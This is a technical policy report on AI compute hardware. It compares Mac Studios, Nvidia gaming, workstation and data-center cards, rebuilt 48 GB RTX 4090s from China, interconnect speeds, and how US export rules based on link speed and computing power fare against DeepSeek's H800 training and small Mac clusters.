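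Large mixture-of-experts models need especially big batches, because different users' tokens go to different experts. If each token is routed to 8 of 256 experts at random, 32 users will need about 163 different experts in a layer. The machine then reads about 20 times as much expert data as for one user and produces 32 times as many tokens, which is a modest saving. With 256 users, it reads nearly all 256 experts, or 32 times as much data as for one user, and produces 256 times as many tokens. The same design that makes these models tolerably fast for one person on a Mac therefore gives data centers a reason to serve hundreds of users from one copy.

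Handling more requests at once makes each token much cheaper. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, runs continuous benchmarks of AI servers. In its *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, H100s cost $2.18 per million tokens when they handle about 16 requests at once, $1.45 at about 31, and $0.59 at about 95. Each user gets slower answers at the cheaper settings.

### Tokens per day and cost per million

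An M3 Ultra generating 21.1 tokens per second day and night, with one model size throughout, produces 1.8 million tokens per day. A 512 GB machine cost $9,499 in 2025, or $8.67 a day over three years, and electricity adds perhaps another dollar a day. The total is about $5.30 per million tokens.

When every user gets 45 tokens per second, each H100 processes 739 tokens per second across the full batch and each newer B200 processes 5,215, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Chip Comparison*. These totals include about 8,000 prompt tokens for every 1,000 tokens of answer, so only about a ninth of the total is output. The chips work in linked groups because no single chip can hold the model. SemiAnalysis estimates that owning and running an H100 costs a very large cloud company $1.17 an hour, and a B200 $1.73.

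| | Mac Studio M3 Ultra, one user | H100, full batch | B200, full batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per second | 21.1 | 82 | 579 |
| Output tokens per day | 1.8 million | 7.1 million | 50 million |
| Cost per day | about $9.70 | $28 | $42 |
| Cost per million output tokens | about $5.30 | $4.00 | $0.83 |

The Mac comes surprisingly close to the H100, but the comparison favors the Mac because the data-center figures include reading eight prompt tokens for every output token, while the Mac's figure includes no prompts. The Mac's figure also assumes that it generates text around the clock, which hardly anyone has a desktop computer do. Used for one hour a day, it generates 76,000 tokens daily, at about $115 per million. At late-2026 prices, a 512 GB M5 Ultra running around the clock would cost about $7.80 per million tokens, assuming that its speed rises in line with its bandwidth.

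So few people will buy one to save money. Viticci (2026), in *M5 Ultra Mac Studio Review*, is enthusiastic about running models at home but concedes that several years of Anthropic's most expensive subscription would cost less and perform better. Privacy is one of his reasons for doing it anyway, and someone who wants to keep a provider from seeing or blocking their requests has a similar reason to pay more.

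The policy implications depend on whether a rule covers using a model or offering it to many people. A single user of a desk-side machine can get speeds in the same range as those a cloud customer gets. But matching the output of one B200 would take about 27 of these Macs, each serving one user, and a popular service needs many thousands of such chips. Total output therefore separates the two kinds of hardware much better than memory capacity does. However, regulators can't take it from a datasheet as a fixed property of a chip, because it depends on the model, the software and the number of users.

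### Long agent tasks

An AI agent works through a task in many turns, reading files and running programs between them. Each turn adds to the context. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that such sessions now dominate traffic on commercial AI servers.

Prompts in coding sessions are much longer than the answers. *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, from the benchmark company Artificial Analysis, gives a mean input of about 27,000 tokens across the real sessions the company recorded, with the longest around 131,000. The company's *AA-AgentPerf* gives a median output of only about 150 tokens. At the speeds Hardware Corner measured with the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model, the MacBook would need 25 seconds to read a typical prompt from scratch and less than 3 to write the answer. The RTX PRO 6000 would need about 10 seconds to read and 2 to write. Doubling the MacBook's memory bandwidth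 would cut its total of about 28 seconds by little more than a second.

If the machine keeps the KV cache from earlier turns, though, it has to process only the new tokens. Quilici and colleagues found that more than 95 percent of the tokens in their agent sessions could come from the cache. The MacBook would then have about 1,350 new tokens to process, which takes 1.3 seconds, and decode would again be the slower stage. Over a task of 100 turns, the model would need about 7 minutes with the cache and 47 without it.

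Prefill therefore accounts for most of the wait when a session starts, when the agent reads a large new file, or when the machine has discarded the cache to make room for another session. These waits can be long even on the fastest Mac. In the DeepSeek V4.1 Flash run on RigBase, the M5 Ultra took 64 seconds to produce its first token after a prompt of 131,000 tokens and 102 seconds after one of 200,000. Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio* notes that most of the work in Artificial Analysis's agent benchmark for local machines is also prompt processing.

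Apple has been improving this weak point faster than the rest. It claims the M5 Ultra has up to 4.3 times the peak AI computing power of the M3 Ultra, while bandwidth rose by 50 percent. Viticci ran personal assistants and coding agents on the new machine for several days and found that they started answering sooner than on its predecessor and stayed fast as sessions grew.

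## Workstation cards and RTX 4090 boards rebuilt with 48 GB

Graphics cards are faster than the Macs and mini-PCs but hold much smaller models. That limit is partly a commercial choice. Nvidia sells the same chip with 24 GB of memory on a gaming card and with 48 GB on workstation and server cards that cost far more. Workshops in China have responded by making 48 GB gaming cards.

### One die under several labels

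Nvidia uses the same die (the piece of silicon inside a chip), called AD102, in the RTX 4090 gaming card, the RTX 6000 Ada workstation card and the L40 server card. The full design contains 144 blocks of processing cores, of which the gaming card uses 128 and the other two cards 142. Leaving some blocks switched off lets a maker sell dies with small defects, so not all of this difference is marketing. A server card doesn't take long to produce when the chip already exists, though The Next Platform (2022) expressed surprise at how soon the L40 appeared.

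Nvidia did the same with the next generation. The GB202 die has 192 blocks. The RTX 5090 uses 170 of them, and the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, which comes in two workstation editions and a server edition, uses 188. Nvidia describes its professional GB202 cards as "configured to serve different usage models and market segments". One of them, the RTX PRO 5000, is slower than the RTX 5090, with only 110 active blocks, about a third fewer, but it has 48 GB of memory instead of 32 GB.

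Nvidia has a strong reason to prefer the professional labels. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell RTX Pro with up to 96GB of VRAM* noted that Nvidia could sell such dies on gaming cards at official prices of up to about $2,000, or on professional and data-center cards for five times as much or more. The RTX 6000 Ada cost $6,799 at launch, according to CG Channel's *NVIDIA unveils Blackwell RTX PRO GPUs with up to 96GB VRAM*. Rental prices differ just as much: *Puro-2B* (2026), a paper about training a small language model on gaming cards, gives $0.31 an hour for an RTX 5090 and $1.89 for an RTX PRO 6000.

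The table includes the rebuilt RTX 4090 for comparison. Computing power is in trillions of 16-bit operations per second. Where Nvidia specifies a rate with 32-bit accumulation, the table uses that rate.

| Card | Die | Memory | Bandwidth | Computing power | Price | Fast link between cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | AD102 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s | 165 | up to $3,840 in May 2026 | no |
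| RTX 6000 Ada (workstation) | AD102 | 48 GB | 960 GB/s | 364 | $6,799 at launch | no |
| L40 (server) | AD102 | 48 GB | 864 GB/s | 181 | – | no |
| RTX 5090 (gaming) | GB202 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 210 | about $2,000 at launch | no |
| RTX PRO 6000 Workstation | GB202 | 96 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 504 | $1.89 an hour to rent | no |
| RTX PRO 6000 Max-Q (workstation) | GB202 | 96 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 439 | – | no |
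| RTX PRO 6000 Server | GB202 | 96 GB | 1,597 GB/s | – | – | no |
| RTX 4090, rebuilt in China | AD102 | 48 GB | about 1,000 GB/s | about 165 | $2,500 to $5,470 | no |

The last column is the same for every card. Even the server cards exchange data over PCIe and lack NVLink.

### What Nvidia changes between labels

The most valuable change is the memory. A stock RTX 4090 has 12 memory chips of 2 GB each, all on one side of the board. On a two-sided professional board, each pair of opposite chips shares one set of wires to the processor, which doubles the capacity but not the bandwidth. For the RTX PRO 6000, Nvidia also switched to 3 GB chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 up close*. The card has 16 chips on each side, for a total of 96 GB, compared with 32 GB from the RTX 5090's 16 chips of 2 GB.

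The professional cards also have error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so the card can detect and repair a bit that has flipped by accident. One person chatting with a model would seldom notice such an error, but it could spoil a job that runs on many cards for weeks. Nvidia lists error correction for all three editions of the RTX PRO 6000.

The cooler mostly determines how many cards fit in one machine. The Server Edition has no fan and depends on the server's airflow. The Max-Q edition draws 300 watts, half as much as the standard Workstation Edition, and a workstation can hold up to four. The standard Workstation Edition has the same type of cooling as the RTX 5090, which rules out most setups with several cards, according to Puget Systems' *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Workstation Edition 96GB*.

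The price also covers software and support. Nvidia's *Blackwell Workstation Edition* (2025) lists enterprise drivers, management tools for IT departments, and certification by makers of professional design software. Owners can also split an RTX PRO 6000 into up to four parts, each with its own 24 GB of memory, so that users' jobs don't compete for memory.

Nvidia also limits the arithmetic speed of gaming cards. AI chips multiply large tables of numbers and keep running totals of the products. Training usually needs those totals in 32 bits, because rounding errors build up in shorter ones. With 32-bit totals, Nvidia rates the RTX 5090 at 209.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, half its speed with 16-bit totals. The RTX PRO 6000 reaches 503.8 trillion either way. *Puro-2B* calls the gaming card's limit artificial, and the ratings support that description, since fewer cores or a lower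 clock speed would slow both kinds of operation equally.

The limit does not apply to 4-bit arithmetic. The RTX 5090 reaches 1,676 trillion 4-bit operations per second and the RTX PRO 6000 about 2,015 trillion. The professional card's extra cores and higher clock speed fully explain the gap. Nvidia therefore slows the gaming card mainly at the arithmetic used for training, and hardly restricts it for running a 4-bit model. Even with the limit, the gaming card is the better deal for training, because at the rental prices in *Puro-2B* a dollar buys about 2.5 times as much 16-bit arithmetic on it as on the professional card.

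Server cards don't always run at full speed either. Nvidia rates the L40 at half the 16-bit speed of the RTX 6000 Ada, although both have the same number of active cores. Fast 64-bit arithmetic, which used to separate scientific cards from gaming ones, is missing from all GB202 cards because the die has very few circuits for it.

### What the license allows

Nvidia's driver license adds a legal difference. Nvidia's *Terms and Conditions* state that GeForce software "is not licensed for datacenter deployment". They also prohibit customers from using the software for commercial hosting or bypassing its technical limits.

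An older Nvidia license for GeForce customers explicitly excludes the sale of the hardware. Nvidia can revoke a customer's right to use the driver, but this license gives it no control over the card. Researchers openly put gaming cards in servers. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (2026), for example, reports experiments on a server with eight RTX 4090s. The license doesn't define "data center", so it is unclear whether a single server in a university laboratory counts as one.

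A company that rents out access to rebuilt cards in a data center would seem to break the data-center and hosting clauses. But the license covers only GeForce and Titan products, and it is less clear whether a GeForce chip on another company's board counts as a GeForce product. The ordinary driver still works on such a card.

### How the 48 GB cards appeared

The trade grew out of US export controls. In late 2023 the United States restricted sales of the RTX 4090 to China. TechPowerUp, citing insiders on forums run by the Chinese company Baidu, reported that factories there then began taking apart cards that had arrived before the ban and reusing the chips and memory for AI.

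Cards with doubled memory became known in August 2024, when a customer of AutoDL, a Chinese cloud provider, found that the company was renting out a China-only version of the RTX 4090 with 48 GB and an RTX 4080 Super with 32 GB. Notebookcheck's *RTX 4090 D with 48 GB and RTX 4080 Super* reports that the customer posted screenshots of log files, but no photographs or speed tests. The screenshots show little more than that AutoDL's machines reported the extra memory.

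Stronger evidence came from a Russian YouTuber's teardown of one of the cards, described in Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration*. The board had memory on both sides and closely resembled Nvidia's previous-generation boards, some of which also had room for chips on both sides. The YouTuber traced the card to Peladin, a Chinese maker of mini-PCs and graphics cards, and thought the board was well designed. The card had a blower cooler, which pushes air out of one end. Windows recognized the card, and it ran with Nvidia's normal GeForce driver.

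The rebuild doesn't seem to have slowed the chip. During a half-hour test, the card held about 2.7 GHz, a little above the 2.52 GHz that Nvidia lists for an ordinary RTX 4090. It ran at 70 degrees Celsius and was extremely loud, at 65 decibels. But the card came from a shop that sells these rebuilds, and half an hour is far too short to show how one holds up over a year in a server.

The YouTuber also mentioned a breach at Nvidia in which hackers obtained internal tools. According to Tom's Hardware, people who modify cards can use these tools to change memory settings without failing the card's security checks. Any proposed lock on memory size in a card's firmware, the built-in software that starts it up, would therefore stop working once the manufacturer's tools leaked.

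### Prices and what a buyer gets

The price of the rebuilt 48 GB cards rose after 2024 but varied widely from seller to seller. In August 2024, TweakTown's *Chinese AI, cloud firms add VRAM to RTX 40 series GPUs* put the card at about $2,500 and the RTX 6000 Ada, also with 48 GB, at $7,000. By April 2025 the rebuilt cards cost 20,000 to 40,000 yuan (about $2,735 to $5,470), according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs*. Some of the sellers were data centers that had more cards than they had customers for, and some of those cards went to individual buyers.

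The card in the teardown cost $4,400 in Russia. TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 modded with 48GB VRAM sells for $3400* describes a water-cooled version. At $3,400, it costs about $71 per gigabyte of memory, half as much per gigabyte as the RTX 6000 Ada at launch. A shop on the same page listed an ordinary 24 GB RTX 4090 for up to $3,840 in May 2026.

The extra memory lets the rebuilt RTX 4090 hold a model like Llama 3.1 70B, which takes 42 GB at a realistic 4.8 bits per parameter and won't fit on an ordinary 4090. With the model loaded, the rebuilt card has room for a context of perhaps 12,000 tokens. The bandwidth ceiling for one user is 1,008 ÷ 42, or 24 tokens per second, compared with 23 on the RTX 6000 Ada, so the rebuilt card should be about as fast as the workstation card for one person using a model of this size. The workstation card keeps its advantage in training, where its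 rated speed with 32-bit totals is 2.2 times as high.

### What a rebuild leaves unchanged

A photograph in coverage of the water-cooled card shows a reading from GPU-Z, a program that identifies graphics cards. TweakTown reports that the card's memory had doubled to 48 GB, but that it had the same 16,384 cores, 384-bit memory bus and bandwidth of just over 1 terabyte per second as an ordinary RTX 4090. Reports on other models describe similar changes. For example, the 32 GB RTX 4080 that TweakTown covered in 2026 keeps its original cores and bus.

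Someone other than the manufacturer can increase a card's memory after the sale by moving its chip to another board, but this doesn't change the chip's computing power. If a law covered all cards with more than 32 GB, an RTX 4090 would be exempt when sold, but the same chip could come under the law once it was moved to a 48 GB board, even though neither the manufacturer nor the shop had done anything wrong. To enforce such a limit, inspectors would have to check cards in use, which is far harder than checking a few manufacturers. A limit on computing power avoids this problem. US export rules score chips on computing power, so a rebuild doesn't change a card's score.

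A rule based on computing power would have to specify the exact operation, and someone should probably measure how fast a card performs it. In its paper on the RTX 4090's generation, Nvidia rated the card at 660.6 trillion 8-bit operations per second with 32-bit totals. In its paper on the following generation, Nvidia listed the same card at 330.3 trillion for the same operation. The first figure may have been a mistake, but a regulator who relied on it would have credited the card with twice its speed.

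### Rebuilt RTX 5090s and the question of scale

Factories have since moved on to the RTX 5090. Khan's *A Huge Inventory Of GeForce RTX 5090* describes a Chinese company that transfers the chip and its memory to new boards with blower coolers for AI systems. Buyers evidently want a version that fits in a server, even without more memory.

Claims about RTX 5090s with extra memory are much less reliable. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba* reported a listing for less than $4,000, about 65 percent of the price of an ordinary RTX 5090. Gerke wrote in *RTX 5090 mit 96 GB in China aufgetaucht* that the price and specifications raise questions. A 96 GB board is technically plausible, because Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 reaches that capacity with the same die. The price is harder to believe, because the seller was offering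 three times the usual memory at a discount during a memory shortage.

A 128 GB version of the RTX 5090, supposedly priced at $13,200, is even more doubtful. HotHardware's *A GeForce RTX 5090 Modded With 128GB VRAM Commands An Eye-Watering Price* traces it to posts by a single leaker, who described the memory as a prototype. The board has 32 positions for memory chips, so each chip would have to hold 4 GB, more than the chips Nvidia uses on its own largest card. According to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 128 GB GPU Spotted*, an earlier 96 GB version of the RTX 4090 turned out to be a one-off.

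The number of rebuilt cards is unknown, and the published estimates rest on very little evidence. Campbell, in *Chinese developers create modified 48GB Nvidia RTX 4090D*, wrote in August 2024 that large cloud platforms were using such cards "in high volumes", but acknowledged that there were no pictures of them. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware estimated that Chinese workshops were converting thousands of RTX 5090s a day. Fox and Lion, who summarize the report in *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026), note that the estimate rests on leaked footage. At 2,000 cards a day, the workshops would convert 730,000 a year if they ran every day, but footage of a production line can't show how many days a year it runs or where its cards end up. Fox and Lion also mention reports that Nvidia has stopped making the RTX 5090 and that custom versions now start at $8,500, so the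 workshops may soon run short of cards.

Some of the work happens outside factories. GamersNexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) is based on travels through Asia, where its reporters met independent repairers who salvage parts from dead boards and modify cards by hand. Rebuilding cards is clearly a real business, given the range of models on offer and more than two years of sales, but its output could plausibly be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand cards a year. In 16-bit arithmetic with 32-bit totals, about six RTX 4090s equal one H200, a data-center chip. On paper, 10,000 rebuilt RTX 4090s would equal about 1,700 H200s, and 500,000 would equal about 83,000.

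## Links between chips as a boundary

Enough rebuilt RTX 4090s can match a group of H200s in arithmetic, but they would make a much worse cluster. An H200 can exchange data with neighboring chips at 900 GB per second over NVLink, while an RTX 4090 has only its PCIe connection, which carries 64 GB per second. Chips that share a large model have to exchange results constantly, so link speed can matter more than arithmetic speed. For about a year, the US legal definition of a restricted AI chip included link speed.

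### Three ways to divide a model

Developers spread a model over many chips because it doesn't fit in one chip's memory, or because one chip would take too long. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the full training of that model at 2.788 million chip-hours, which is about 318 years on a single chip. There are three main ways to divide the work:

- Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a group of consecutive layers. A chip runs a token through its own layers, then sends the result to the chip that holds the next group. It sends one short list of numbers per token.
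- Tensor parallelism gives each chip a part of every layer. All the chips work on the same token at the same time and combine their partial results, usually twice per layer, before any of them can continue.
- Data parallelism gives each chip, or each group of chips, a complete copy of the model and different text to learn from. After each training step, the chips average the changes they have calculated. They communicate once per step, but they send as many numbers as the model has parameters.

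Apple's developer video *Explore distributed inference and training with MLX* describes two ways to split a model across several linked Macs. Pipeline parallelism lets them hold a larger model but doesn't speed up the answer, because each token still has to pass through all the layers in order. Tensor parallelism does speed it up, but the Macs have to communicate far more often.

Mixture-of-experts models add a fourth method, expert parallelism, which places different experts on different chips. In nearly every layer, each token then has to travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to travel back.

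### Link speeds in one unit

Published link speeds are easy to misread because network makers count bits per second in one direction, while Nvidia counts bytes per second in both directions combined. The table converts all speeds to GB per second. The NVLink figures are totals for one chip.

| Link | One direction | Both directions |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink 6 (Vera Rubin) | 1,500 to 1,800 | 3,000 to 3,600 |
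| NVLink 5 (Blackwell) | 900 | 1,800 |
| NVLink 4 (H100) | 450 | 900 |
| NVLink on the H800 | 200 | 400 |
| PCIe 5.0, 16 lanes | 64 | 128 |
| InfiniBand network card, 400 Gb/s | 50 | 100 |
| DGX Spark network port, 200 Gb/s | 25 | 50 |
| Thunderbolt 5, one cable | 10 | 20 |
| Home internet, fast fiber at 1 Gb/s | 0.125 | 0.25 |

The table gives a range for NVLink 6 because its specification has changed. Nvidia advertises 3,600 GB per second for each chip in its Vera Rubin platform. According to IntuitionLabs, Nvidia's later specification pages list 3,000 GB per second and mark it as preliminary. Schilling also reports in *Für Vera Rubin* that Nvidia lowered the specification. Either figure is more than 20 times what a PCIe 5.0 slot carries. Many home internet connections are much slower than the one in the table, especially for uploads.

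### Communication time for one token

Communication time has two parts. Latency is a fixed delay for every exchange, however small. Transfer time depends on the amount of data and the bandwidth of the link:

communication time = exchanges × latency + bytes sent ÷ bandwidth

Suppose two machines divide DeepSeek-V3 by tensor parallelism and generate an answer for one user. Between layers, the model represents each token as about 7,000 numbers, or 14 kilobytes at two bytes each. The machines exchange this much data twice in each of the 61 layers, so each machine sends 14 kilobytes 122 times per token, or about 1.7 megabytes.

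*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports measured latencies of 3.3 microseconds over NVLink and 3.6 over RoCE, a fast form of Ethernet that the DGX Spark's port can also use. The Thunderbolt and home internet latencies below are assumptions. Two Sparks couldn't hold this model at 4 bits, so their row illustrates only the link.

| Link | Latency per exchange | Latency per token | Transfer time per token | Total per token |
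|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink 5 | 3.3 µs | 0.41 ms | 0.002 ms | 0.41 ms |
| DGX Spark port | 3.6 µs | 0.44 ms | 0.07 ms | 0.51 ms |
| Thunderbolt 5 | 10 µs (assumed) | 1.2 ms | 0.17 ms | 1.4 ms |
| Home internet | 20 ms (assumed) | 2,440 ms | 14 ms | about 2.5 s |

Nearly all of this time is latency. NVLink has 36 times the bandwidth of the Spark's port but saves only a tenth of a millisecond per token. A single M3 Ultra took 47 milliseconds per token for a DeepSeek model of this size, so 1.4 milliseconds over Thunderbolt would hardly matter. If the latency were 50 microseconds instead of 10, the time over Thunderbolt would still be only about 6 milliseconds. Apple's own demonstration, in which four Mac Studios generated text nearly three times as fast as one, also suggests that Thunderbolt is good enough for a single user.

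Tensor parallelism over home internet is hopeless, but pipeline parallelism might be tolerable. If two people each held half the layers, each token would need one round trip over the internet, which takes about 40 milliseconds. Adding the M3 Ultra's 47 milliseconds per token gives about 11 tokens per second, which is still faster than most people read.

Bandwidth becomes important when a company serves many users at once. Zhao and colleagues calculate a case in which each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Each token goes to nine experts, with one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back, so a chip transfers about 6 megabytes per layer. A 50 GB/s InfiniBand card takes 121 microseconds to transfer that much data. The chips alternate between two groups of requests, which doubles the time per layer. The model's 61 layers then take 14.8 milliseconds, which limits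 each user to 67 tokens per second, however fast the chips calculate.

At 900 GB per second, the same formula gives a limit of about 1,200 tokens per second, compared with 14 over a Thunderbolt 5 cable. These limits leave out latency, which matters more on the faster link. Over NVLink, two exchanges add 3.3 microseconds of latency each, about as much in total as the 6.7-microsecond transfer, so the limit would fall from 1,200 to roughly 600. On the InfiniBand card, latency would add only about 5 percent to the transfer time.

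### Communication time for averaging updates

Data-parallel training depends far more on bandwidth than on latency. A full set of updates for DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 1,342 GB. If two copies of the model train in parallel, each has to send that much to the other after every step.

Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek report training on about 273 billion tokens per day at just under 20 seconds per step, or 63 million tokens per step. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took roughly 235,000 steps. The table shows how long the exchanges would take if all the updates went through a single link.

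| Link | One exchange | 235,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink 5 | 1.5 seconds | 4 days |
| PCIe 5.0 | 21 seconds | 57 days |
| DGX Spark port | 54 seconds | 5 months |
| Thunderbolt 5 | 2.2 minutes | 1 year |
| Home internet | 3 hours | 80 years |

A cluster does much better because thousands of links share the load. The layout in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* implies two copies of the experts, which contain nearly all the parameters, each spread over 1,024 chips. Each chip has about 1.3 GB of updates to send, which takes 26 milliseconds of a 20-second step on a 50 GB/s card. Owners of desk-side machines can't spread the load this way unless they have hundreds of machines on a fast network. They could instead average less often, and some training methods do so only once in hundreds of steps.

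### The 600 GB/s test

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered a chip only if its total transfer rate was at least 600 GB per second, counting both directions and all connections except those to memory, and its computing score was at least 4,800. A chip could reach that score with 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

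The rule applied to chips that "have or are programmable to have" the 600 GB/s rate, so a maker couldn't avoid it by adding a limit that customers could remove in software. The rate excluded connections to memory; otherwise, a chip with fast memory but no way to work closely with other chips would have met the first condition.

Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both limits. NVLink gives the A100 600 GB per second and the H100 900. For China, Nvidia made the A800 and H800, with NVLink reduced to 400. The H800's PCIe connection adds 128, for a total of 528, still below the limit. The H800 matches the H100's speed in the 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic that AI uses, although Zhao and colleagues note that Nvidia also reduced its 64-bit speed. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says Nvidia designed its China chips around the link-speed limit.

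A year later, the bureau dropped the test. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) attributes the change to public comments, recent technology and an analysis of how the first rule had affected national security. In the new rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) was more specific. It had learned that some chips outside the old limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". (The document is oddly inconsistent on this point. In a reply to one commenter, the bureau wrote that it was keeping the transfer-rate test, but the new criteria don't include one.)

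The new rule scores chips on computing power and on computing power relative to chip area. The bureau added the second measure to prevent what an official quoted by Export Compliance Daily called "chiplet workarounds", in which buyers string together several smaller chips to replace one restricted chip. That concern makes sense only if buyers can link the smaller chips well enough to use them together, so the bureau had evidently stopped relying on slow links to prevent such workarounds.

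### What DeepSeek did with slower links

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, eight to a server. NVLink connected the chips inside each server, and InfiniBand connected the servers. NVLink offered 200 GB per second in each direction, of which about 160 were usable. Each server had eight InfiniBand cards, one per chip, to compensate for the slower NVLink.

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, sending tokens to experts on other servers would still have taken about as long as the calculations. If the chips had finished communicating before they started calculating, they would have spent about half their time waiting.

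DeepSeek changed both its software and its model to reduce delays from communication between chips. A scheduling method called DualPipe has the chips calculate for one batch while data for another is in transit, so most of the communication adds no delay. The model sends each token to experts on at most four servers. When several of those experts are on the same server, the token crosses the slower InfiniBand network to that server only once, and NVLink distributes it from there. DeepSeek also saved enough memory to train without tensor parallelism, which Zhao and colleagues call inefficient on the H800 because of its reduced link bandwidth.

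These measures used up to 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each chip just to move data, and they required a great deal of skilled engineering. But the training worked, and DeepSeek reports that it hid nearly all the communication between servers. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the final training run cost $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments.

DeepSeek never trained the same model on H100s for comparison, so it is unknown how much performance it lost to the slower links. Less skilled developers would probably have lost more. The number of chips may have limited DeepSeek more than the speed of the links did. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000.

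Link speed still matters. An H800's links to the other chips in its server have 20 times the bandwidth of a Thunderbolt 5 cable, and its links to other servers have five times the cable's bandwidth. DeepSeek showed that good engineers can work around a cut from 900 to 400 GB per second, but engineers using a cluster of Macs would have to work around a much larger one.

### One chip or four

The 2022 limit would still separate most desk-side machines from data-center accelerators. An RTX PRO 6000's PCIe 5.0 connection carries 128 GB per second in both directions combined, and the DGX Spark's network port carries 50. Even six Thunderbolt 5 cables used at once would carry 120. The DGX Station exceeds the limit because its graphics chip exchanges data with the main processor at 900 GB per second.

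The M5 Ultra is harder to classify. Apple builds it from four dies, and the connection between its two halves carries more than 4,400 GB per second, which is faster than current NVLink. Apple doesn't say whether that figure counts one direction or both. The M5 Ultra exceeds the old limit more than sevenfold if each die counts as a chip, but is far below it if the whole package counts as one chip, because then only external connections matter. The 2022 rule also required a computing score of 4,800, so the links alone would not have made the M5 Ultra a restricted chip.

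Counting the package as one chip makes more sense. US export rules already define integrated circuits to include multichip circuits, and nobody can take the dies out of a Mac and connect them to a hundred others. Each Nvidia Blackwell accelerator would also count as one chip, although it consists of two dies joined at 10,000 GB per second.

But this reading also gives manufacturers a way around the test. If a rule restricts only hardware with both fast links and high computing power, a company could put many dies into one package, give it slow external connections, and sell it without restriction, even if it had several times the computing power of an H100. To prevent this, the rule would need a separate limit on the computing power of the whole package.

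### How good a divider link speed is

Among whole machines, link speed separates consumer from data-center hardware better than any memory specification does. Current NVLink has at least 150 times the bandwidth of a Thunderbolt 5 cable. A Blackwell Ultra has only about seven times the memory bandwidth of an M5 Ultra Mac, which can have more memory. Link speed is also harder than memory to change after the sale, as the rebuilt RTX 4090s show.

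A limit on link speed would also affect ordinary owners very little. Games run on one card, and one person using a language model on two machines needs low latency far more than high bandwidth. Most people who need hundreds of GB per second between chips train large models or serve them to many users, which are the activities most hardware rules are meant to cover.

The main objection is that a slow link doesn't make a fast chip harmless. DeepSeek trained one of the best open-weight models of its time on H800s, which passed the test. Buyers can partly make up for slow NVLink with network cards, as DeepSeek did, and a limit on chips doesn't cover these cards because they are separate products. The test also misses server cards without NVLink, such as Nvidia's L40, and a company can fill a data center with them to serve models that fit on one card.

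Makers are also improving the links on desk-side machines. Nvidia put a 200 Gb/s port on the DGX Spark so that owners could connect several. Since macOS 26.2, Macs with Thunderbolt 5 can read and write each other's memory directly, which reduces latency by avoiding most of the operating system's work. Because this improvement came in a software update, a machine's latency can fall after purchase, although the bandwidth of its ports stays the same.

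Link speed therefore works better as a condition for exempting a machine than for restricting a chip. A rule that restricts only chips with fast links will miss powerful chips with slow links, which can still be useful in a cluster. A machine with both slow links and modest computing power is poorly suited to a large cluster, so a regulator could exempt it with little risk, at least where the concern is large-scale training or serving many users.

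Even an exemption would need a limit on link speed, and the range of workable limits is shrinking. The limit would have to be below the H800's total of 528 GB per second, since DeepSeek showed what that chip can do. It would also have to be above the 128 GB per second of a PCIe 5.0 slot, or the exemption wouldn't cover ordinary gaming PCs. PCIe 6.0 doubles that speed to 256 GB per second, and PCIe 7.0 to 512. Once gaming PCs have PCIe 7.0 slots, their graphics cards will have almost the same total link speed as the H800.

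## Linking Mac Studios and workstations into small clusters

Four Mac Studios joined by Thunderbolt cables can run a trillion-parameter model at almost 30 tokens per second. Before a software update in December 2025, linking Macs let owners load larger models but often slowed the answers, according to the technology site Noqta. Any limit on memory per machine now matters less, because a buyer can add another machine to gain both memory and speed. But these clusters remain small and somewhat unreliable.

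### From the cable to the model

Apple describes the system in layers. The bottom layer is Thunderbolt 5 cables, the same kind used for displays and external drives. The next layer is RDMA (remote direct memory access), the feature in macOS 26.2 that lets Macs exchange data directly between their memories. JACCL, an open-source library from Apple, uses RDMA for group operations, such as adding up partial results from all the machines. The top layer is MLX, Apple's machine-learning framework.

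Many owners use Exo, an open-source program built on MLX by the British company Exo Labs. It finds the linked machines and divides the model among them based on each machine's resources and the speed of the links, according to Daniliants' *exo*. Other programs can now do the same job. For example, LocalAI supports both JACCL and a simpler ring method, according to its *(experimental) MLX Distributed Inference*.

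RDMA helps mainly by cutting latency. Geerling puts the delay per exchange at 300 microseconds before the update and less than 50 after it. DeepSeek-V3 needs 122 exchanges per token with tensor parallelism. These would take 37 milliseconds at 300 microseconds each, nearly as long as one M3 Ultra takes to produce a whole token, but 6 milliseconds at 50 microseconds each.

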